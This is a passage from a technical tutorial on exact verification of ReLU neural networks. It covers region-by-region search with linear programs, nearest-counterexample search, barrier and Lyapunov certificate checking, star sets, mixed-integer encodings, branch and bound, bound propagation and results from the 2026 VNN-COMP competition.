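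If the input set isn't convex, the search can miss regions. For example, two squares that touch at one corner form a connected set, but no facet leads from one square to the other. We can cut such a set into convex pieces and search each piece separately. The set also needs an interior, which it lacks if a property fixes one of the inputs at a single value. In that case, we should substitute the value into the network and then search in the remaining dimensions.

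Vincent and Schwager state without proof that all regions are connected through neighbors. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that a missed region would be disjoint from all the regions found, which is impossible because the regions cover the whole space. This proof has a gap, since a missed region that shares no facet with the found ones can still touch them at a corner or border other missed regions. The conclusion is still correct, and the segment argument closes the gap.

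Xu and colleagues give a different proof for networks with one hidden layer. If the current and target patterns differ in K neurons, at least one of these neurons must change state at the current region's boundary. Otherwise the inequalities for all K neurons would be redundant, and the current region would contain the target region, since both satisfy the remaining inequalities. Flipping that neuron leaves K − 1 differences, so repeating the argument reaches the target in K crossings.

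In deeper networks the route can be longer. In the one-input network from the section on flipping, 111 and 011 differ in one neuron, but going between them takes three crossings, through 110 and 010.

### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid mid-air collisions. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 hidden neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one for each advisory. Researchers often use these networks and ten safety properties as a benchmark. Property 3 requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

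Vincent and Schwager checked Property 3 on four of the networks. On each region, their program computes which inputs lead to the forbidden advisory, and it stops as soon as this set is nonempty. They compared it with a method based on face lattices, which they describe as the fastest existing exact method of its kind, and with the verifiers Reluplex and Marabou. Each method used a single processor core. Times are in seconds:

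| Network | Property 3 | Vincent and Schwager | Face lattice | Reluplex | Marabou |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N1,7 | fails | 0.01 | 6.66 | 2.15 | 0.70 |
| N1,8 | fails | 0.01 | 5.45 | 4.32 | 1.49 |
| N3,8 | holds | 19.72 | 9.35 | 231.28 | 40.13 |
| N5,6 | holds | 31.92 | 17.28 | 366.39 | 54.07 |

The face-lattice method pushes the whole input set through the network one layer at a time, splitting it where neurons switch. It produces no result until it has processed the last layer, whereas the region search can stop at the first violation. The face-lattice method therefore takes about as long on a network that violates the property as on one that satisfies it.

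If the property holds, the search has to cover every region, in whatever order, because any region it hasn't visited could still contain a violation. On the two networks that satisfy Property 3, the face-lattice method was about twice as fast.

The 0.01-second times are probably a poor measure of how long searching takes. Xu and colleagues checked Property 3 on all 45 networks with their own search, and for every network that violates it, they found a violation in the first region they visited. Violations of Property 2 were harder to find, and for most of them the search visited up to about 10,000 regions.

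These comparisons are several years old, so the times are not a reliable ranking of current verifiers. Vincent and Schwager published theirs in 2022 and ran it on a 2013 laptop with GLPK, a free LP solver.

Most of the computing time in this search goes to solving the flip LPs. To avoid some of them, Vincent and Schwager first compute the smallest box around the region. If an inequality holds everywhere in that box, it is redundant, and the program can drop it without solving its flip LP. They found that this removes up to 90% of the redundant inequalities. Even so, listing all 93,298 regions of a network that models an airplane taxiing under camera control took 44 hours on a desktop computer.

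### One layer at a time

Xu and colleagues search the layered regions described earlier. Each time their program finds a region of one layer, it searches that region for the next layer's regions before moving on. Each search is like a search on a network with one hidden layer, with the region of the earlier layers as the convex input set, so the one-layer completeness proof applies at every level.

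Before each search, the program screens out the neurons whose switching surfaces don't cut through the current input set. In the running example, screening the second layer inside each of the first layer's four triangles gives:

| Triangle (neurons 1 and 2) | Neurons that can switch inside it | Regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 3 and 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 and 4 | 3 |
| 01 | 3 | 2 |
| 00 | none | 1 |

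Screening alone is enough for the triangle 00 because it leaves no neuron to flip. In the triangle 10, both neurons survive the screening, but one of the four combinations (1010) is empty, and only a feasibility LP detects this.

Screening reduces the worst-case number of patterns to check at a level from 2^M to 2^T, where M is the number of neurons in the layer and T is the number that remain after screening. The reduction is largest for small input sets. When each input varies by at most 0.02 around (0.8, 0.5), no neurons remain and the search visits only one region.

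If the input set is a box, screening the first layer doesn't require LPs, because each neuron's preactivation is a single linear function of the input and interval arithmetic gives its exact range. In later layers, the input set is a general polyhedron and screening takes up to two LPs per neuron, but it may make many later feasibility LPs unnecessary.

Xu and colleagues also used this search to test the robustness of the digit classifier mentioned earlier. When each pixel could change by at most 0.01, the search found counterexamples for 11 of the 50 test images and proved the classifier robust on the other 39.

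### Nearest regions first

Breadth-first search isn't ideal for finding the nearest input of another class, because the region where it finds its first counterexample may not contain the nearest one. Xu and colleagues therefore shrink the input set during the search. Each time they find a counterexample, at some distance d, they restrict the rest of the search to inputs closer than d. Once no unvisited region remains within that distance, the last counterexample found is the nearest one.

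GeoCert, the algorithm of Jordan and colleagues, visits the regions in a better order by keeping a queue of facets instead of patterns, sorted by distance from the original input. It repeatedly removes the nearest facet from the queue. If that facet lies on the decision boundary, GeoCert stops and returns the facet's nearest point. Otherwise, it crosses the facet and adds the facets of the region on the other side to the queue. It computes the distances with programs like the nearest-input ones in the previous section.

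To see why the order matters, take p = (0.9, 0) in the running example, where y = 0.8, and look for the nearest input with y ≤ 0 in the L∞ norm. The point p is in the region of 1110, which has three edges inside the box:

- neuron 4's edge, x2 = 1/4, at distance 0.25
- neuron 3's edge, x1 = 1/2, at distance 0.4, where y falls to 0
- neuron 1's edge, x1 + x2 = 0, at distance 0.5

The region of 1110 therefore contains an input with y = 0 at distance 0.4. But GeoCert first removes neuron 4's edge from the queue, at distance 0.25, and crosses it into the region of 1111. There the decision boundary is x1 − x2 = 1/4, at distance 0.325. This is the smallest distance in the queue, so GeoCert stops and returns (0.575, 0.325) after visiting two of the ten regions.

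This answer is the nearest counterexample because the program always takes the nearest facet out of the queue. The true nearest counterexample is at some distance ρ from p. Until the program finishes, the queue must contain the first facet on the segment between them that the program hasn't yet taken out. That facet is at most ρ from p, so the program never takes out one farther away than ρ. A facet on the decision boundary can't be closer than ρ, so the first one the program takes out is at exactly that distance.

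Every distance taken out of the queue is a proven lower bound on ρ, so if the search runs out of time, it still returns a radius within which the class can't change.

Jordan and colleagues speed up the search with a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the score difference can change with distance. If the original class is ahead by g at some point, the decision boundary is at least g/L away from that point. Their program sorts the queue by the sum of this distance and the facet's distance from the input, which postpones regions where the original class is far ahead. The constant also gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary before the search starts. In the running example, y changes by at most 4 per unit of L∞ distance, so the boundary is at least 0.8/4 = 0.2 from p.

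They compared GeoCert with an exact mixed-integer program on 128 images of the digits 1 and 7. Both methods found the same distances, but the mixed-integer program was faster. These are the average times in seconds:

| Hidden neurons | Norm | GeoCert | Mixed-integer program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 | L∞ | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 70 | L2 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 40 | L∞ | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 40 | L2 | 21.9 | 5.8 |

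On a third network, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither method finished within five minutes, but GeoCert had better lower bounds by then. For five randomly chosen images, its bounds were between 1.36 and 2.50, while the mixed-integer program's were 1 or 2. Part of this difference comes from the setup, because the mixed-integer program tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on. An image whose true distance is 3.9 would get a bound of 2, however fast the solver is.

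### Following a safety boundary

Some properties concern only a surface inside the input set. A barrier certificate is a function b of a system's state, such as a drone's position and speed. It is positive at the states where the system may start and negative at unsafe states. If the system can never cross from b ≥ 0 to b < 0, it never becomes unsafe. We therefore have to check the direction of motion only where b = 0, and when b is a ReLU network, only some of its regions contain such points.

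To find out whether a region does, we add one equation to its feasibility LP:

- find x in the input set
- subject to g_i(x) ≥ 0 for every hidden neuron i, and Cx + d = 0

Here Cx + d is the formula for b on the region. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, call this the boundary LP. To find a first region on the boundary, they take a safe point with b > 0 and an unsafe point with b < 0. Since b is continuous, it must be 0 somewhere on the segment between them, so they sample points along the segment and test the regions containing them. From this first region, they try flipping each neuron, use an LP to identify the neighbors, and keep only those whose boundary LP is feasible.

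For a small case, let b = y + 1/4 in the running example, so that the states with y ≥ −1/4 count as safe. The boundary is a line with two kinks:

| Region | Boundary inside it | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1111 | x1 − x2 = 1/8 | (1, 7/8) | (1/2, 3/8) |
| 1101 | x2 = 3/8 | (1/2, 3/8) | (3/8, 3/8) |
| 1001 | x1 + x2 = 3/4 | (3/8, 3/8) | (−1/4, 1) |

A search from 1111 runs the boundary LP on seven regions and keeps these three. It never reaches the regions of 0110, 0100 and 0000.

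The check on each region is often an LP as well. If the state x moves with velocity f(x), then b changes at the rate C·f(x), which must not be negative on the boundary. If f is linear, we can check this by minimizing C·f(x) under the constraints of the boundary LP. Suppose the state moves straight toward the origin, so f(x) = −x. In the region of 1111, C is (2, −2) and the rate is −2·(x1 − x2), which is −1/4 everywhere on the boundary. The state leaves the safe set there, so the certificate fails in the first region. If f is nonlinear, the region's constraints are still linear but the objective isn't, and Zhang and colleagues use a nonlinear solver if simpler tests are inconclusive.

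This search follows only one connected piece of the boundary, the one that separates the starting states from the unsafe states. The other pieces don't matter for safety, because any path from a starting state to an unsafe one has to cross the separating piece. Zhang and colleagues assume that each of the two sets is connected. If either set has several parts, they repeat the search for each part.

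At a kink, b has more than one formula and no gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore also check the places where boundary regions meet, which in the example above are the points (1/2, 3/8) and (3/8, 3/8). The number of combinations of regions to check can grow exponentially. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, from November 2025, removes this step for systems without a free control input. It proves that the system can't leave the set b ≥ 0 if and only if C·f(x) ≥ 0 at the boundary points of each "valid" region. A region is valid if the surface Cx + d = 0 passes through its interior or contains one of its facets. The condition is exact, so if it fails in any valid region, the certificate is wrong.

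The theorem assumes that b is 0 only on the boundary of the set b ≥ 0. With b = y, the running example would violate this assumption, because y is 0 throughout the regions of 0000, 1000, 1100 and 0100. A slight shift of the threshold fixes the problem.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier exact method on several control problems:

| System | Inputs | Layers × neurons | Boundary regions | SEEV | Earlier method |
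| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darboux (a polynomial system) | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s |
| obstacle avoidance | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s |
| spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 298.7 s |
| eight-dimensional test system | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 hours |

Verification time depends more on the number of boundary regions than on the number of neurons. The network with 1,024 neurons was the quickest to verify because its boundary passes through only 15 regions.

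This suggests training networks to have fewer boundary regions. Zhang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that penalizes different activation patterns at boundary points in the same cluster. For a spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, the strongest penalty reduced the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627, and the certificate still covered as much of the safe set. But one obstacle-avoidance network lost about 6% of its coverage when the penalty reduced its boundary regions from 40 to 13.

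Vincent and Schwager similarly restrict their search for the states from which a system reaches a given target set. They trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to predict the next state of an oscillator, and chained ten copies of it to predict ten steps ahead. The chained network has 33,946 regions. If the network's function is continuous and has a continuous inverse, the states that lead to a connected target set also form a connected set. The search can then start at one such state and expand only from regions that contain such states. It visited 2,735 regions, and the computation took 1 minute instead of 16.

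We can use the regions' formulas to check that an inverse exists. One exists if, for each size r, the determinant of the top-left r × r block of C is nonzero and has the same sign in every region. Vincent and Schwager had to check only the 248 regions of the original network, because chaining invertible functions gives another invertible function.

### Searching in parallel

A single queue is hard to share among many processors, since each must check which patterns the others have already found. Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids this problem by searching one layer at a time, as Xu and colleagues do. The regions inside one first-layer region never overlap those inside another, so processors can search different first-layer regions without sharing a list of visited patterns. A processor that finds a region can also pass it immediately to an idle processor,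 which starts on the next layer inside that region.

Hyperlyve also finds facets differently, by passing each region's inequalities and the center found by the largest-ball LP to Qhull, a program for computing convex hulls. Qhull returns all the facets and corners at once, so Hyperlyve does not need to solve a flip LP for each neuron. Yarbrough and colleagues expect Qhull to be the better choice with few inputs and many neurons, and flip LPs to become preferable as the number of inputs grows.

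They compared the program with Vincent and Schwager's and with Relucent, the program of Gaines and Bi. All three ran on a 64-core machine with a limit of one hour per network. Times are in seconds:

| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Regions | Vincent and Schwager | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| lunar lander | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Stanford Bunny (a 3D shape) | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 | 71.5 | 5.2 |
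| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 | 1,212.3 | 8.0 |
| TaxiNet (airplane taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 |
| Rejoin (aerospace control) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 |

Yarbrough and colleagues advertise a speedup of more than 150 times for Hyperlyve, measured against Relucent on ACAS Xu. Against Vincent and Schwager's program on the same network, the speedup is about 44 times. Some of the speedup must come from the 64 cores, but the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the better algorithm. Hyperlyve has no advantage on small networks, and in three of the eight tests another program was slightly faster.

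The tests also included two Lyapunov networks, in which many switching surfaces meet at the origin. Yarbrough and colleagues report that Vincent and Schwager's program returned incorrect results on both. The rule for neighboring patterns allows for such intersections, so the errors may come from the code or its numerical tolerances rather than from the theorem.

Hyperlyve is mainly used to certify Lyapunov functions. The network V must be 0 at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path of the system. To check that V is positive, Hyperlyve evaluates it at the corners of each region, which Qhull has already computed. To check that V decreases, it bounds C·f(x) from above. The coefficients C are constant on a region, so the only nonlinear part is the system's motion f. If the bound is too loose, Hyperlyve tightens it with linear programs and then splits the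 region. It skips a box around the resting point, where every coordinate is below 10^−6, because V can't decrease at the resting point.

Yarbrough and colleagues tested whether listing the regions is worth the effort by giving the same networks to two leading verifiers that treat the whole input set as one problem, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck. Both ran with the same one-hour limit, and α,β-CROWN had a GPU. These are the times in seconds to confirm valid Lyapunov functions:

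| System | Inputs | Hidden neurons | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pendulum | 2 | 16 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 48 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| robot arm | 4 | 42 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 |
| epidemic model | 5 | 24 | 139.7 | over 1 hour | 3.2 |
| epidemic model | 7 to 10 | 24 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2 to 3.3 |

The networks have at most 48 hidden neurons, which keeps the number of regions manageable. The other two verifiers have difficulty because they have to bound the network and the system's nonlinear motion together.

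For invalid functions, the programs' speeds depend on how common the violations are. Early in training, all three programs found a first counterexample in two or three seconds. Late in the training of the robot-arm function, only one region still contained a violation. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck timed out. Hyperlyve can also continue past the first violation and return one counterexample from every region that fails, which gives the next round of training more counterexamples to use. For an early version of the Lorenz function, it returned 221 counterexamples in 12 seconds.

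## The same linear programs inside other exact verifiers

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the two verifiers that Yarbrough and colleagues compared with Hyperlyve, don't list regions. Like most exact verifiers, they fix the states of a few neurons, leave the others open, and try to settle the property for all the matching regions at once. They fix more neurons only where this fails. If they have to fix every neuron, they are left with the linear program of a single region.

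### Fixing one neuron at a time

Let 01?? stand for the partial pattern in which neuron 1 is off, neuron 2 is on, and neurons 3 and 4 are open. Once every neuron in the earlier layers has a fixed state, the preactivation z_j of the next neuron is linear on the matching inputs. Two linear programs give its range:

- minimize, then maximize, z_j
- subject to g_i(x) ≥ 0 for every neuron i fixed so far, and x in the input set

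If z_j takes both signs, we split the problem into two cases, one for each state. Otherwise the neuron has only one state here, so we fix it.

For 01??, z4 is −x1 + x2 − 1/2. Its maximum is −1/2, reached where x1 = x2, so neuron 4 is off and needs no split. Neuron 3 needs a split because z3 = x1 − x2 − 1 ranges from −1 to 1. We get the patterns 0110 and 0100 without considering the infeasible 0111 and 0101.

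Xu and colleagues use the same programs to screen a whole layer before searching it. Working neuron by neuron rules out more patterns, because each split adds a constraint to the later programs. After screening, the partial pattern 10?? still has four candidate patterns, one of them empty. If we first fix neuron 3 on, the minimum of z4 becomes 1/2, so neuron 4 must be on and the search never reaches the empty pattern 1010.

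On the whole running example, this procedure makes nine splits and ends with the ten regions. It solves 28 linear programs, two for each neuron in each case. We then solve the output LP in each region, as before.

### Star sets

Several verifiers carry out this procedure with star sets. Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use this data structure to represent the sets of values that a network can compute. A star set consists of all points

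c + a1·v1 + … + am·vm

whose coefficients a1, …, am satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. If the coefficients are the network's inputs, the center c and the vectors v describe the current layer's values as a function of the input, and the inequalities describe which inputs we are considering. For 01??, the second layer's preactivations are

(z3, z4) = (−1, −1/2) + x1·(1, −1) + x2·(−1, 1), with x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≥ 0 and x in the box.

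So a star set stores the recursion for Ak and dk together with the region's inequalities so far. A layer's weights change only the center and the vectors. Fixing a neuron as on or off adds an inequality, and fixing it as off also sets its coordinate to zero. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead stores inequalities on the layer's values. To apply each layer's weights, it computes all the corners of the polyhedron, moves them and converts the result back to inequalities, which takes more work.

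The number of star sets can double at every neuron. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which extends the method to images, gives a worst case of 2^N sets after a layer with N neurons. It also notes that finding a neuron's exact range takes a lot of computation. Verifiers therefore compute a faster bound first and solve the two LPs only if that bound includes both negative and positive values.

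Tran and colleagues also have a faster version that never splits and keeps one larger set containing all the true values. The verifier nnenum combines both approaches, using larger sets where they are enough to prove the property. Its exact mode builds on *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* by Bak, Tran and colleagues.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

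We can also hand the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Suppose we know that a neuron's preactivation z always lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. We add a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and write the neuron as:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)
- h ≤ u·δ

If δ = 1, the second line becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z and z can't be negative. If δ = 0, the last line becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0 and z can't be positive. The values of δ therefore give the activation pattern, and fixing all of them gives the region's output LP again, in the form with a variable for every neuron.

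Plate and colleagues point out that stable neurons don't need a δ. The running example needs four, since every neuron is unstable over the box. Over the small box of ±0.02 around (0.8, 0.5), it needs none, so the problem is a single linear program.

*An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) gives an early encoding of this kind. The result has to be a mixed-integer program, although the paper calls it a linear program. The feasible set of a linear program is convex, and the graph of ReLU is not, because it has a bend.

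The encoding is correct for any valid l and u, but loose values slow the solver down. Plate and colleagues find that interval arithmetic typically makes l and u grow exponentially with the number of layers. Solving two linear programs per neuron gives tighter values but takes extra computation.

### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex is a modified simplex method. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it lets a neuron's z and h temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs the violations as it runs. It splits on a neuron's state only if the repairs don't resolve the violations.

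Suppose we want an input of the running example with y = 1/2. In simplified form, the search could go like this, with each cell giving z and then h:

| Step | Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 1/2 | −1/2, 0 |
| repair neuron 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 3/4 | 0, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2, 0 |
| repair neurons 1 and 2 | (3/4, 0) | 3/4, 3/4 | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1/2, 0 |

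Every row satisfies the layer equations and h3 − h4 = 1/2. In the first row, neuron 3 has h = 1/2 although its z is negative. Raising z3 to 1/2 moves the mismatch back to the first layer, and changing the input removes it. The last row gives the values the network computes at (3/4, 0), and we found it without a split.

Repairs can also cycle, and then a split is needed to guarantee that the search ends. Each split fixes a neuron by replacing its ReLU with linear constraints. In the worst case, every neuron is fixed and the simplex method solves the feasibility LP of one region.

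Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), it adds more reasoning procedures and a way to split the problem across several processors.

NeuralSAT comes from the same tradition, but uses more techniques from programs that solve logic puzzles. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of neuron states responsible and avoids repeating it. In the running example, if neuron 1 is off, then z4 = −h2 − 1/2, which is negative whether neuron 2 is on or off. Neuron 4 therefore cannot be on when neuron 1 is off, and recording this combination rules out four of the six infeasible patterns.

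### Relaxing the undecided neurons

So far, we could bound a preactivation with linear programs only after fixing all the earlier layers. To bound the output while neurons are still open, we have to replace them with something linear. The standard choice is a triangle. For an open neuron with l < 0 < u, we require only:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two lines bound ReLU from below, one along each of its two pieces. The third joins the ends of its graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The mixed-integer encoding gives the same triangle if we let δ take any value between 0 and 1 and then eliminate it.

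Neurons 1 and 2 of the running example have l = −2 and u = 2, so the third line is h ≤ z/2 + 1. At z = 0 it allows h to be anything up to 1, while the true value is 0. Using these triangles, linear programs give −1 ≤ z3 ≤ 2 and −5/2 ≤ z4 ≤ 3/2, which determine the triangles for the second layer. We can then bound y over the whole box:

| Method | Bounds on y |
| --- | --- |
| intervals, layer by layer | −3/2 to 3 |
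| LP with triangles | −9/8 to 2 |
| true range | −1/2 to 1 |

The output would reach the interval bound of 3 only if h1 and h2 were both 2. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 would both have to be 2, which is impossible in the box. The triangles link h1 and h2 to the inputs and imply h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, so the sum is at most 3 rather than 4. But they still allow values that the network can't produce. For example, the LP reaches its maximum of 2 at the input (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 3/2, while the real network has h1 = h2 = 1 there and outputs 1.

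The LP's bounds are valid because every computation of the network satisfies the constraints. The feasible set may also contain points the network cannot produce, so the LP's maximum can be too high but never too low. Fixing a neuron replaces its triangle with one of the ReLU's two linear pieces, h = z or h = 0. When every neuron is fixed, only values the network can produce remain, and the LP gives the exact range of y on the region.

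### Branch and bound

Branch and bound uses the relaxed LP on large sets of inputs and splits only the sets where the bound isn't good enough:

1. Take a partial pattern, starting with the one in which every neuron is open.
2. Compute l and u for the open neurons, relax them, and bound the output. If the bound proves the property, or the LP is infeasible, this pattern is finished.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input that the LP found. If the output violates the property, stop and return the input.
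4. If it doesn't, choose an open neuron and continue with two new patterns, one for each of its states.

Here is the search for a proof of y ≤ 1.2 on the running example:

| Fixed neurons | Upper bound on y | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2 | split neuron 1 |
| 1 off | 1 | finished |
| 1 on | 17/9, or about 1.89 | split neuron 2 |
| 1 on, 2 on | 1 | finished |
| 1 on, 2 off | 1/4 | finished |

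The proof has three finished cases, which cover three, four and three of the ten regions. We never had to split neurons 3 and 4.

Recomputing l and u after a split can avoid further splits. With neuron 1 off, z3 can't exceed 1. If we kept the old limit of 2, the bound for this case would be 4/3 instead of 1, and we would have to split again.

A property that is close to failing also takes more splits. For example, y ≥ −0.6 is true, but with neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, the triangles give only y ≥ −3/4. If the search keeps splitting, it reaches the LPs of individual regions, where the bounds are exact. There are finitely many patterns, so the search always finishes, but it can take exponentially many steps because the problem is NP-hard.

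Some verifiers split the input box instead of a neuron. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give a two-neuron network where this works poorly. It computes the larger of two inputs p and q, each between 0 and 1, as ReLU(p) + ReLU(q − p). The first neuron's input is never negative, and relaxing the second neuron gives an upper bound of 3/2, while the true maximum is 1. However often we halve the range of p, the piece next to p = 1 still contains inputs on both sides of the line p = q, and its bound stays above 1. If we split on the second neuron instead, the output is q in one case and p in the other, so the bound is 1 in both.

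Their own tool cuts the input space along a neuron's switching surface, or along a linear bound on it in deeper layers. It then uses linear programs that involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far, so they are much smaller than programs for the whole network. On ACAS Xu, it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, an older tool that halves one input's range at a time.

### Bound propagation instead of linear programs

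Branch and bound may have to bound thousands of partial patterns, and each one takes several linear programs if we also recompute l and u. The fastest tools mostly avoid these programs by using bound propagation, which starts with the formula for the output and replaces one layer at a time with linear bounds until only the inputs are left.

For an upper bound on y = h3 − h4, we replace h3 with the top line of its triangle, 2/3·(z3 + 1), and h4 with 0. That leaves 2/3·(h1 + h2). Replacing h1 and h2 with their top lines gives 2/3·(x1 + 2), which is at most 2. This matches the LP's bound and takes only multiplications and additions.

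The difference, as *GEAR* (2026) explains, is that an LP uses all the sides of each relaxation at once, while bound propagation has to choose one for each term. When we need a lower line for a neuron, we can take h ≥ α·z for any slope α between 0 and 1. A lower bound on y uses such a line for neuron 3, and the choice of slope changes the result:

| Slope α for neuron 3 | Lower bound on y |
| --- | --- |
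| 0 | −3/2 |
| 3/8 | −9/8 |
| 1 | −7/4 |

All three bounds are valid, and the best one equals the LP's bound. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method also used in training. It can stop at any time and still have a valid bound, because the slopes act like the multipliers of a dual program. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) derives a bound of this type and shows that every allowed choice of multipliers gives a correct lower bound on the LP's optimum.

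Bound propagation also has to account for the splits. If we fix all four neurons on, the output formula is 2·x1 − 2·x2 − 1/2. Its minimum over the whole box is −9/2, below the region's true minimum of −1/2, because the inputs aren't yet restricted to the region. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for multipliers that include these restrictions in the bound. Since x1 − x2 can't be negative in this region, we can subtract β·(x1 − x2) from the formula for any β ≥ 0 and still have a lower bound. With β = 2, the inputs cancel and we get −1/2. This is the same identity that proved the output LP's minimum, but the verifier found the multiplier without an LP solver.

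These calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so a GPU can work on many partial patterns at the same time. Standard LP solvers are designed for CPUs and gain much less from a GPU. Even if the bounds are somewhat looser, processing more patterns is often faster than solving an LP for each one.

These tools still use LP and mixed-integer solvers. According to the tool descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN switches to a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, using l and u from bound propagation. Vibecheck also includes a mixed-integer solver, and NeuralSAT uses Gurobi for linear programs. An LP solver is also useful once every neuron is fixed, because it finds the best multipliers, while gradient steps may only come close to them.

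Exact LP bounds can also help on hard problems. *Fit-LRP* (2026), which verifies control systems, optimizes the final linear bound exactly on CPUs. It needs far fewer subproblems as a result, and can beat GPU-based branch and bound on some of the hardest instances. Verifiers may not always have to choose between LPs and GPUs. *B³-PWL* (2026) solves batches of linear programs on a GPU inside branch and bound, although for general piecewise linear optimization rather than network verification.

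### Results of the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP ran for the seventh time in July 2026, with thirteen tools. Its main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. On each benchmark, a tool gets up to 100 points relative to the best tool, so the maximum total score is 2,400.

| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Instances solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | bound propagation, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
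| 2 | Vibecheck | several, including GPU branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes (simpler sets than stars), branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | learned conflicts, bound propagation | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
| 11 | nnenum | star sets | 489.3 | 1,378 |

Vibecheck was new, and its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. Marabou didn't take part.

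The 2025 competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had eight teams. Ladner and colleagues note that GPU-based bound propagation with branch and bound won in both years.

Checking the ACAS Xu properties has become much faster. When ACAS Xu's creators first checked the ten properties, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance.

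The total score is a poor guide to how well star sets work, since nnenum entered only about half of the benchmarks and lost points for wrong answers. Individual benchmarks are more informative. Each cell gives the number of properties proved, followed by the number of counterexamples found:

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | nnenum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139, 47 | 139, 44 |
| LinearizeNN (controllers) | 4 | 59, 1 | 59, 1 |
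| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 400–800 | 45, 17 | 45, 17 |
| TLL (two-level lattice networks) | 2 | 20, 12 | 3, 11 |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logic formulas) | 2–100 | 50, 50 | 3, 28 |
| CORA (images) | 784–3,072 | 25, 127 | 21, 1 |

nnenum's low total on CORA comes almost entirely from missed counterexamples, and it proved nearly as many properties there as the winner did. On TLL, it found nearly all the counterexamples but few of the proofs, even though the networks have only two inputs. So the number of inputs alone doesn't determine whether a set-splitting method will work. The number of neurons that are unstable over the input set probably matters more, since each one can double the number of sets. The TLL instances cover a large input box and use networks with up to 67 million parameters.

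Even the winner solved only 38 of the 60 image-robustness problems in one benchmark. Many of the 60 were chosen because α,β-CROWN had been slow or had timed out on them.

### When to list the regions anyway

Branch and bound is usually better for a yes-or-no question about one input box, because it can settle many regions with one bound. Listing the regions makes more sense when the answer depends on all of them. Examples are the exact set of outputs a network can produce, or the complete set of inputs that violate a property, which NNV can compute with star sets. We can also reuse the list. To check twenty properties of one small network on the same box, we can find its regions once and then solve only output LPs.

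The other good case is a question that combines the network with something nonlinear, such as the motion of a physical system. For example, Hyperlyve did better than α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck on the robot arm and the epidemic models. But verifying a Lyapunov function doesn't always require a list of regions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80 problems in a VNN-COMP benchmark of Lyapunov functions with six inputs, where the time limit averaged under 30 seconds per problem.

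## What the queries cost

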